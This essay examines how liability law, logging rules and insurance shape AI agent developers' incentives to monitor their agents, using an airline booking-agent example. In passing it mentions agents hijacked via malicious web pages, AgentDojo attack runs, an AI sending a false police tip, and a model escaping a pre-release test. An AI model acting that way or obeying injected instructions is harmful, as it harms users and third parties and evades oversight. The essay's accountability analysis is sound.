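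Strict liability removes the need to argue about whether the developer took enough care. It also affects how much a developer uses its agent. Suppose the developer collects all of the $350,000 in value that its agent creates each year. Even with the package, incidents cost an average of $300,000 a year (6% × $5 million). Under a negligence rule, the developer keeps $230,000 after paying for the package, so it continues to run the agent even though the total cost to society exceeds the agent's value by $70,000. A strictly liable developer that paid for every loss would withdraw the agent or limit it to safer tasks.

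A duty to keep records can change a developer's incentives even if no accident occurs. In the earlier example where full traces let victims link every incident to the developer, the package raised the developer's expected payments by $50,000 a year, on top of the $120,000 price. The developer would buy the package if the expected fine for not keeping records exceeded $170,000 a year. If inspectors check one developer in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $1.7 million.

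### Why Shavell combined liability with regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He gave two reasons to prefer lawsuits. Firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and courts spend money only on cases where someone claims harm, while regulators have to supervise everyone. He also gave two reasons to prefer regulation. A firm may own too little to pay for the harm it causes, and it may escape a lawsuit because victims can't identify it or have each lost too little to sue.

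Both halves of this argument apply to agents. The airline's software firm knows better than any official whether a hold on shared bookings is worth $50,000. But a passenger may never learn that an agent canceled their seat, and few people would hire a lawyer over one missed flight.

Shavell's formal model from the same year shows how regulation and liability can work together. A regulator that can't tell risky firms from safe ones should set a lower standard than it would if there were no lawsuits, and let liability push the riskier firms to exceed it. Requiring the full $120,000 package for every agent would waste money on an agent that only drafts replies, because the package prevents only $40,000 in losses there. Basic logs would be a more sensible minimum, and they would also make lawsuits more effective by helping victims find out which company's agent harmed them.

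Liability matters most when the victims are outsiders, who, as in Tsoy's model, can't put market pressure on a firm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches the same conclusion from a review of economic models of accidents. (Trout works for AIUC, the company that certifies and insures agents.)

### A presumption against missing records

Suppose the law presumes that a developer without records is responsible for a loss, meaning that a court must assume so unless the developer disproves it. Under this rule, a developer without records has an 80% chance of having to pay the full $5 million after an incident, compared with 50% for a developer with records.

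The developer expects to pay $400,000 a year without the package (10% × 80% × $5 million) and $150,000 with it (6% × 50% × $5 million). It saves $250,000, so it buys the package. In the earlier example, keeping records raised the developer's payments because it was harder to sue without them. The presumption removes that advantage of keeping no records.

It also gives the developer a reason to buy both parts of the package. Even if tracing alone prevents no incidents, it cuts expected payments from $400,000 to $250,000 and costs only $70,000. Adding the holds and alert staff costs $50,000 and saves another $100,000.

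A presumption can be too strong. The package saves this developer $250,000 but saves society only $200,000, so the developer would buy it even at $220,000, spending the extra money to protect itself in court rather than to protect passengers.

### Developers with little to lose

A developer with only $1 million in assets can't pay more than that, so the package lowers its expected payments from $80,000 (10% × 80% × $1 million) to $30,000 (6% × 50% × $1 million). That saves $50,000, which is less than the package's $120,000 cost. Under these rules, a developer needs at least $2.4 million in assets for the package to pay for itself.

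Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay the damages a court could order. Increasing the damages from $5 million to $50 million would make no difference to a developer with $1 million. Such a developer still has some reason to spend on safety, because it can't lose in court money it has already spent. Trout describes this effect, which the economist Randolph Beard identified. If the developer spends $120,000 on safety, it has $880,000 left to lose. At a 3% chance of having to pay, this reduces its expected loss by only $3,600 a year. Shavell points out that the effect matters less when accidents are rarer.

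Some of the best evidence that firms respond to this problem comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examines a rule that, from 2001, made it harder for drillers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy by requiring them to buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. If bankruptcy had been encouraging small drillers to take risks, their behavior should have changed more than that of large drillers.

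The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that after the rule took effect, small drillers' violations of water-protection requirements dropped noticeably, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower found that most of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

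The large drillers serve as a comparison group because general advances in drilling or a change in inspections should have affected them too. Part of the improvement came from bad firms leaving rather than from firms becoming more careful. A rule that reaches judgment-proof agent developers could likewise reduce harm but also drive out small developers, including some that might have been worth keeping.

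### Software under the EU's new liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces EU rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

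In the airline's case, the software firm would be a manufacturer. The airline would be one too if it offered the agent under its own name, and the model provider could be liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. Victims can claim the full amount from any company that is liable. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from its importer or authorized representative.

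Several provisions suit agents well. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. It is also liable for harm from a defect introduced by a later update if it controlled that update. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability to the victim, so a developer whose agent was too easy to hijack couldn't defend itself by blaming the malicious web page.

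A manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The manufacturer's own knowledge doesn't matter, so a developer gains nothing under this defense by failing to monitor its agent.

### What a claimant has to prove

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, they can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

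The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive's introduction gives the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by EU or national law. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

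This rule is weaker than the presumption in the running example because a company has to disclose only the evidence "at [its] disposal". A developer that never recorded a run can argue that it has nothing to disclose. If no law required the developer to keep logs, the missing trace doesn't by itself create a presumption. The claimant could still argue that the lack of records made the case excessively difficult to prove, but a court would have to accept that argument and also find a defect likely.

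National courts may interpret the directive's presumptions differently. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's review of draft national laws as of June 2026, notes that the directive doesn't define "excessive difficulty" or "obvious malfunction". Sweden interprets the presumptions as in effect reversing the burden of proof, although the directive says it avoids doing so.

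Lawyers for manufacturers are telling clients to keep better records. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) recommends documentation detailed enough to rebut claims of a defect, and Reed Smith, another law firm, recommends robust documentation of software updates and AI systems. This advice suggests that the directive has made thin records look riskier, though it doesn't show what companies will do.

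### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive would cover little or none of the $5 million loss in the running example. Only natural persons can claim, so the airline can't recover the half it bears. The passengers are natural persons, but most of them have lost money on a new ticket or a hotel, and the directive excludes this kind of pure economic loss.

It covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, as well as damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction of data not used for work. A developer could therefore be liable if its agent deleted someone's only copies of family photographs, but not if the agent deleted a company's customer database or photographs that the owner could restore from a backup for free.

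This is a serious gap for agents that book, buy and pay. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Victims can still use other laws. For example, a passenger might have a claim against the airline for breach of contract, but would have to prove it without the directive's help.

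In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have filled part of the gap. It would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI for any kind of damage that national law recognizes. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Agent incidents in 2026 revived the argument over AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive probably wouldn't cover a model that broke out of a test before release, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it hasn't put on the market or into service.

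### Uneven adoption

An EU directive generally gives people rights against private companies only after their country has written it into national law. The deadline for the new Product Liability Directive is December 9, 2026, and several countries are likely to miss it. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Croatia and Lithuania had followed by August 2026, and eight other countries had published bills, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated). The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that the lower house of the German parliament had passed a law in October.

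Other countries were far behind. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Austria's government had expected to send a bill to parliament in the fall but had not done so by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People harmed by software in countries that are late may have to rely on older law for a while.

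The national laws should be nearly identical, since the directive forbids stricter or more lenient rules except where it permits them. One exception is the defense for undiscoverable defects. Jones Day reports that, as of June, Finland planned to leave it out, while Germany and Sweden planned to keep it.

Agents on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change to the product's purpose or performance that the original risk assessment didn't foresee and that makes the product more dangerous. Giving a booking agent the power to issue refunds might qualify, but rewording its instructions probably wouldn't.

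### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring observability directly. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control, and requires them to monitor the system and report risks.

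These record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. An agent that changes airline bookings wouldn't normally count as high-risk, even if it could cancel thousands of flights.

A July 2026 amendment also delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For systems built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

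Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. This rewards developers for launching early and leaving the design unchanged, even when a redesign would make the agent safer. But many companies change their agents' components every few months, so their exemption may not last long.

The delay also weakens the product directive. Until a law requires an agent to keep logs, failing to keep them isn't a violation that lets a victim claim a presumption of defect.

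Logs kept for six months may be gone before a victim sues. Victims have three years to sue under the product directive, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If an agent injures someone in July and the developer deletes the log in January, the developer may have obeyed the AI Act and still have no log to disclose when the victim sues the following summer. A better rule would make developers keep the trace of any run that led to a complaint or an alert until the deadline for lawsuits had passed.

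### Incident reports and lawsuits in the United States

The main US state laws on frontier AI require reports of serious incidents but don't require a trace of each agent run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert the authorities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

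The developer of the airline's agent would rarely have to report anything, because both laws focus on catastrophic risks and the companies that train the most powerful models. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but not a wrongly canceled booking. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't have qualified either, since it injured nobody.

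Reporting deadlines also depend on detection. A 15-day limit that starts when the developer discovers an incident does not shorten the time before discovery. To encourage monitoring, a reporting law needs either a separate duty to look for incidents or a penalty for missing incidents the developer should have found.

Victims of ordinary incidents have to rely on lawsuits. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame, and the law doesn't help victims find evidence.

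In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer had a screenshot of the conversation, but the passenger who lost a seat in the running example would not have one. Most people also wouldn't bring a case for C$650.

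Congress is considering broader rules, none of which has become law. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three other proposals in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing underinvestment in observability, because it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

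### Logs that satisfy the inspector

A duty to log may produce logs that nobody can use. Article 12 sets out what the logs should help people do, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain. A developer could record only the time of each run and any error codes. In the airline's case, such a log would show a successful cancellation, because every tool reported success.

The best test of a log is whether someone can use it to explain an incident. An inspector could quickly identify a useless log by picking ten past runs and asking the developer to show what the customer requested, what the model received and which tools it called.

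A logging duty also doesn't require the holds and alert staff. The judgment-proof developer with $1 million wouldn't spend $50,000 on them, since they would cut its expected payments by only $20,000 (4% × 50% × $1 million). A logging duty must therefore be combined with a duty to monitor, or with liability that the developer can pay.

### Lighter rules for small firms

A uniform duty to buy the package would burden small firms most, as an audit fee does. Lawmakers have responded by easing the rules. The AI Act already made allowances for small and medium-sized firms, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment extended several of them to firms with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. These firms can use simpler technical documents and face lower maximum fines.

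Liability is least likely to deter small firms, so by Shavell's reasoning they need regulation more than large firms do. The AI Act caps fines for breaking its logging rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and smaller firms face the lower of the two caps. A developer with €5 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of at most €150,000. If inspectors check one firm in ten each year, the expected fine is €15,000 a year, far below what would make the package worthwhile in the running example.

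Record-keeping rules would make more sense if they were based on what an agent can do rather than on its developer's size. A two-person firm needs good records if its agent moves other people's money, but few if the agent drafts emails. Governments could reduce the burden by publishing a standard log format and free software for it.

### Passing the bill along

The product directive doesn't let companies limit their liability to the injured person, but they can use contracts to divide the cost among themselves. Gibson Dunn and Reed Smith advise clients to review their indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into a product can even agree to give up its right to recover money from that firm.

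This doesn't necessarily weaken safety. Suppose a law makes the airline jointly liable with the developer with $1 million in assets, and the presumption from the running example applies. Together they expect to pay $400,000 a year without the package and $150,000 with it. The developer's share falls from $80,000 to $30,000, and the airline's from $320,000 to $120,000. The airline saves $200,000, so it has good reason to pay the $70,000 that the developer needs to make the package worthwhile.

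Joint liability can therefore lead a wealthy customer to supervise a developer that cannot pay damages in full. The airline must be able to check that the traces and holds exist, the same problem it faced when choosing an agent. An indemnity can make matters worse if the airline relies on it and stops checking, because a promise to cover $5 million is worth at most $1 million if that is all the developer owns.

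## Insurance

A developer that buys insurance pays a premium every year, and the insurer pays for any loss the policy covers, up to a limit. The insurer can therefore cover damages that the developer could not pay in full. Without insurance, such a developer might escape some of the damages, but with insurance it has to pay the premium even in years when its agent causes no harm. The insurer bases the premium on the risk, so it has a reason to find out how well the developer monitors its agent.

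### From application to claim

Suppose the law requires the airline's software firm to insure its full liability for the agent. When the firm applies for a policy, it describes what the agent can do, how many bookings it handles and how the firm monitors it. An underwriter, the insurer's specialist in assessing risk, checks the answers, perhaps by testing the agent or reading an audit report. The insurer then sets a premium, a deductible (the part of each loss the firm must cover) and conditions, such as keeping traces for three years. The insurer may also monitor the agent during the year. After an incident, a claims adjuster works out what happened, whether the policy covers it and how much to pay.

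A fair premium equals the average claims the insurer expects to pay. Under the presumption against missing records, that premium is $400,000 a year without records and $150,000 with the full package. The package costs $120,000, so a developer that buys it pays $270,000 in total, $130,000 less than it would pay without records. Even a firm with $1 million in assets saves this much, whereas without insurance the package would save it only $50,000.

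If the insurer can't check whether a developer keeps records, it has to charge everyone the same premium. A developer that buys the package then gets nothing back for its $120,000.

Checking a developer's application before setting the price works better than refusing to pay its claims if it lied. A developer that lies pays the $150,000 premium and skips the package. If the insurer discovers the lie after an incident and refuses to pay, passengers go uncompensated and the developer can lose at most its $1 million, an expected cost of $80,000 a year (10% × 80% × $1 million). Lying therefore costs $230,000, which is less than the $270,000 cost of honesty. If the insurer instead checks first and charges $400,000 to each liar it catches, honesty is cheaper once it catches more than 48% of them.

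The effect of insurance on record-keeping also depends on liability rules. Without the presumption against developers with missing records, the developer in the earlier example expected to pay $100,000 a year without traces and $150,000 with them. A well-informed insurer would then charge developers more if they kept traces.

### Moral hazard and the value of a signal

A developer with insurance has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Once the insurer has set the year's premium, the developer could dismiss the staff who answer alerts and keep the savings while the insurer pays for the extra incidents.

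Insurers usually use deductibles to give policyholders a reason to take care. Spending $50,000 on holds and alert staff lowers this developer's chance of owing damages in a given year by two percentage points (4% × 50%). The developer would therefore keep them only if its deductible were at least $2.5 million ($50,000 ÷ 2%), but it has only $1 million. The insurer has to find some other way to check that the developer is taking care.

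*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) shows when extra information improves a contract between one party who chooses how much effort to make and another who sees only the result. For example, a repairman's pay might depend on how long a machine keeps running, but the machine can also break down because of a component he doesn't control. If both sides can find out which component failed, a better contract pays him more when it was the one he doesn't control.

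More generally, Holmstrom proved that a signal improves the contract if, and only if, it carries information about effort that the result alone doesn't. Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of result x together with signal y when effort is a. The signal is useless when

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

because effort then affects only h, which contains the result but not the signal. Any other signal helps, however noisy, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

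A developer's incident history alone is weak evidence of whether it has the safety package. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have the package, and each year 6% of those with it and 10% of those without it have an incident. After a year without an incident, the chance that a customer has the package rises only from 50% to 51%. After an incident, it falls to 37.5%. A log showing that staff answered every alert within five minutes would be much stronger evidence.

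Holmstrom points out that the parties can save money by checking the signal only after a bad result, or at random. An insurer therefore doesn't need to read every trace, but the developer has to keep them all in case the insurer asks for one. The theorem doesn't show that tracing is worth $70,000, because it doesn't put a value on the signal. It also assumes that both parties see the same signal, so it doesn't directly apply to a log that the developer can edit.

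Customers may treat a large insurance policy as a sign of quality. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models professional firms that rely on AI and differ in how well their staff can still catch its mistakes. A good firm can prove itself by promising to pay for errors, since the promise costs a careless firm more. If an insurer takes over most of that cost and charges every firm the same, the promise proves much less. In the model, one promise can separate good firms from bad over a range of contract sizes whose width is at most proportional to

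W + (1 + λ) × q × K

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the most the insurer can pay, q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how good the firm is, and λ is the insurer's markup. For a firm with $1 million, an insurer with $10 million and a 20% markup, this comes to $1 million if the insurer never audits and $7 million if its audits succeed half the time. The result is purely theoretical, and Bauer works for a compliance firm. But it is a good reason for an airline to ask what an insurer checked before accepting a policy as proof that an agent is safe.

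### Silent coverage and exclusions in 2026

Insurers have taken on most of their agent risk without pricing it. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent coverage, meaning coverage under policies that neither name nor exclude the risk. Several of the group, including Trout, work for AIUC, and others work for insurers and brokers, so they would gain from a larger insurance market.

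Silent coverage gives developers no reason to keep records, because an insurer that never asks about agents charges the same premium whether or not records exist. Underwriters may also underestimate the risk. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

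Insurers are adding exclusions for AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, filed optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", so it applies equally to an agent that cancels bookings and a tool that drafts emails.

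An exclusion removes moral hazard, which may make a wealthy developer more careful. It gives a developer that can't pay damages little reason to take more care, and it leaves that developer's victims with less to recover. Good records don't help either developer regain cover, because the exclusion applies however well they monitor their agents.

Some insurers now cover AI explicitly. They either add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit, or sell a separate policy for failures such as invented answers and data leaks, with limits of up to $50 million. That would be more than enough for the airline's developer, but Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

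Papers on agent insurance treat detailed logs mainly as something insurers should require, which doesn't mean that today's policies require them. AIUC links insurance to logging by insuring agents that meet its own standard, but that standard accepts screenshots as evidence of logging.

Records matter more when a policy excludes failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. The exclusion might apply if the airline's model misread the customer's request, but the insurer should pay if the scaffolding dropped a passenger from the list. To find out which happened, an adjuster might have to rerun the request on the model alone, which is possible only if someone kept the full input. US courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, so a missing trace could help the developer collect. An insurer that writes this exclusion should therefore make traces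 a condition of cover.

The exclusion also weakens the reward for safety. Suppose model errors cause 70% of incidents. The fair premium for the other 30% is $120,000 without records and $45,000 with the package, so the package would save $75,000 in premiums. It would save the firm with $1 million another $35,000 on claims that the firm now has to pay out of pocket. The total saving of $110,000 no longer covers the package's $120,000 price.

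### Setting a price without a history of claims

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but they have few claims involving agents. An insurer would need a year of data from about 700 developers with the safety package and about 700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the annual risk of an incident from 10% to 6%. Agents might change during that year. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months.

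One proposal is to estimate the risk from tests. Its formula for the premium multiplies the severity of a typical loss by its probability and the amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once, and divides by one minus the insurer's profit margin. Tests under ordinary conditions would provide the probability, and deliberate attempts to make the agent fail would show how bad a loss could get. The formula is a sketch because it doesn't include values for the adjustments.

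Insurers can sometimes price a risk well with little data. In the 1970s, they put the chance of a serious nuclear incident at about one in 400 reactor-years, which later experience showed to be roughly right. A government report from the same era put it at one in 20,000. Agents may be harder to price, because a developer can replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a reactor runs for decades.

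Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask model providers and cloud companies for information during the policy year. A provider may be able to show which tools an agent calls, how often it takes high-impact actions and whether human approval steps work as intended. A developer would find this evidence harder to fake than its own logs. Providers would have little of this evidence for customers whose contracts forbid them to store anything.

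Discounts also have to be large enough to influence developers. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on safety reports. On a $400,000 premium, a 25% discount saves $100,000, which is less than the package costs, while a 40% discount saves $160,000. The fair discount in the running example would be 62.5%.

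### Pricing each run from its trace

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes trace-economic underwriting, in which the insurer estimates the likely loss from each run, given the customer, the task and the trace, instead of charging everyone who uses a product the same premium.

Software first sorts the actions in a trace into classes such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain it is, how late in the run it comes and how clearly an investigator could attribute a loss to it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. Fixed rules then combine the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms. For a loss of known size S, larger than the deductible D, the expected claim is

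p × v × (1 − ρ) × min(S − D, C)

where p is the chance of a claim, v measures how clearly the agent caused the loss, ρ is the share the customer keeps and C is the policy limit. Take a run with a 2% chance of a $100,000 loss, a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit. If v is 0.9 and the customer keeps 10%, the expected claim is $810.

In a simulation of 25,000 runs, a flat insurance price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, while a price based on traces differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, and some financial companies underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would eventually leave, which would raise the price for everyone else.

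Much of this accuracy is built in, because the method's rules also generated the losses it had to predict. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are sensible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review doesn't confirm the dollar amounts, which come from public incidents rather than insurers' claims. On 5,000 real coding runs, the trace score ranked risk only moderately better than chance, at 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

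Xu and colleagues found that accurate premiums left the worst losses unchanged, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. They then added a rule that sends a run for review when the expected saving exceeds the cost. On 1,000 real coding runs, the rule cut the average loss in the worst 5% of runs by 72%, to $3,100, while sending 18.8% of runs for review. A panel of AI reviewers did equally well but had to look at 51.3% of runs. Nobody stopped any of these runs, so the 72% depends on assumptions about how much loss a review prevents.

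For the airline's developer, too, tracing alone lowers the fair premium under the presumption, from $400,000 to $250,000, but doesn't save any passenger's seat. The holds and alert staff lower the premium by another $100,000 because they prevent incidents. An insurer that asks only for logs would therefore reward the developer for producing evidence without making passengers any safer.

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, such as a fixed set of tasks and permissions, because an insurer needs comparable runs to learn from. The method therefore covers a booking agent but not a general-purpose assistant that can do anything on its user's computer.

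### Automatic payment from a deposit

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes insurance that uses traces to trigger payment. The developer writes a promise that a program can check, for example that an email agent will write only to addresses on a list. The developer also sets a payout for breaking the promise and deposits money in escrow in a smart contract. As the agent works, software records each tool call and sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record so far, so the user can detect any later change to the record.

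A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond, which the developer keeps if the claim fails. The developer has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier. If the trace is missing or doesn't match the fingerprint, the user wins. This works like the presumption against missing records, but the user doesn't need a court. Recording costs less than a cent per session in blockchain fees and adds less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call.

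Hua and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs from three collections of agent tasks. The table shows how many of the violating runs the system detected.

| Tasks | Runs with violations | Detected from original records | Detected from structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks on agents) | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not retested |
| τ³-bench (airline and retail service) | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
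| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Total, with AgentDojo unchanged | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

All of the improvement came from τ³-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. The original records showed a customer's consent only in the text of the conversation. Hua and colleagues gave the agents a tool that asks for permission and stores the answer as data, so a program could compare what the customer approved with what the agent did. The format of a log can therefore matter as much as having one. In the airline's case, such a tool would help only if its question made clear that the cancellation covered both passengers.

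The AgentDojo result probably overstates how well the system would work in practice, because Hua and colleagues already knew the attacks when they wrote the promises. For example, one promise banned messages containing a specific phishing link. False alarms rose slightly with structured records, from 6.7% to 7.4% of the 298 runs without a violation. Three language models labeled the τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs by majority vote, and people agreed with the labels on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

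The system also depends on the developer to install the recorder honestly. A developer that leaves one tool unrecorded can break promises about that tool without leaving evidence.

Despite its name, the system is closer to a security deposit than to insurance. The developer's own money pays every claim, and a developer with $1 million can't deposit $5 million. Only a registered party to the session can file a claim, so the customer who typed the request could claim for the canceled booking, but the second passenger couldn't.

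### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout argues that this can happen when firms are already less careful, for example because they lack assets, are racing for market share or are overconfident. Whether it does happen depends on the customers, the risk, the insurers and how they compete. Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to improve safety when the risk is a catastrophe that harms outsiders. The airline's agent is a mixed case. Its developer may be unable to pay damages and some victims aren't its customers, but the losses are moderate and the airline bears half of them.

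American anesthesia is one of the most encouraging precedents. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the anesthesiologists' professional society responded by pooling confidential records of past claims and using them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices got premium reductions of 15% to 25%. Trout and colleagues report that the death rate among patients fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, to about one in 100,000. Other improvements in medicine must explain some of the drop, but the project shows how insurers can use records of individual accidents to improve practice across a profession.

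Nuclear plant operators already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979. Afterward the industry created an inspection body, INPO, and a mutual insurer, NEIL, which its customers own. An operator must join INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. Serious incidents then declined sharply. Trout concludes that mutuals may be better than ordinary insurers at solving an industry's shared problems. But federal regulators were also pressing the industry, and INPO once got a plant owner's top executives fired by leaking damaging information to them.

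### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest existing market to agent insurance. Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it reduces losses. First, in a survey of German businesses, cyber losses at insured firms rose about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Second, as ransomware spread, the gap in claims as a share of premiums between the best and worst 25% of cyber insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020.

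Neither comparison is strong. Firms that buy insurance may already take more care, which is the same selection bias that affects studies of audits. An insurer can also lower its claims as a share of premiums by raising prices or choosing safer customers. Trout and colleagues doubt that pricing explains the whole gap, but they acknowledge that scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurers improve security.

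Insurance can even encourage ransomware, because criminals know that an insured victim has money to pay. This risk should matter more for attacks that hijack an agent than for accidents an agent causes, like the airline's.

Cyber insurers also have a limited stake in prevention. Policies cover only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach, so an insurer saves 28 cents for each dollar of loss it prevents. Insurers pass about half of their cyber premiums on to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. If reinsurers also cover half of the insured losses, the original insurer saves only 14 cents.

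Some insurers may discourage companies from keeping records that would help others learn from a breach. After a breach, insurers typically bring in a lawyer, who hires the investigators. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that companies suppress the findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. An insurer that has to pay the damages shares its customer's reason for not wanting a damaging report.

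### Cover for smart contracts

A company that both reviews code and insures it should have a strong reason to review carefully, since it pays for losses from the flaws it misses. Sherlock reviewed and insured Euler's code but still missed the flaw in the donation function. After the theft, it approved a $4.5 million claim and quickly paid $3.3 million of it.

The approved claim was about 2% of the roughly $200 million stolen, so Sherlock bore a smaller share of the loss than the airline's developer does in the running example. One missed flaw doesn't show that the arrangement fails, and the payout was a larger penalty than most auditors face. But how much the arrangement encourages care depends on how much cover the reviewer sells. If AIUC certified the airline's agent and insured it for $1 million, AIUC would pay at most 20% of a $5 million loss.

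### When many agents share a model

An insurer relies on only a few of its customers having claims in the same year. Suppose it insures 1,000 developers that all have the package. It collects $150 million a year in premiums and expects 30 claims, and if incidents are independent, it will usually pay between 20 and 40. If a model provider then releases an update that makes 300 of the agents cancel whole bookings, and the developers owe damages in half of these cases, the insurer faces another $750 million in claims, or five years of premiums.

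Adding customers doesn't solve this problem. Xu and colleagues show that, as an insurer grows, the variance of its average claim per customer approaches

q × (1 − q) × (M − N)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure, and M and N are the average claims with and without one. In this example M − N is $750,000. If q is 1% a year, the standard deviation stays near $75,000 per customer, half of the premium, however many customers the insurer has. In their simulation, a heavy surcharge for extreme losses raised the chance that premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought insurance.

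Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Many developers keep a second provider ready, which helps during an outage but not when the first model keeps running and makes mistakes. Insurers mostly protect themselves with low coverage limits and exclusions for failures of the underlying model.

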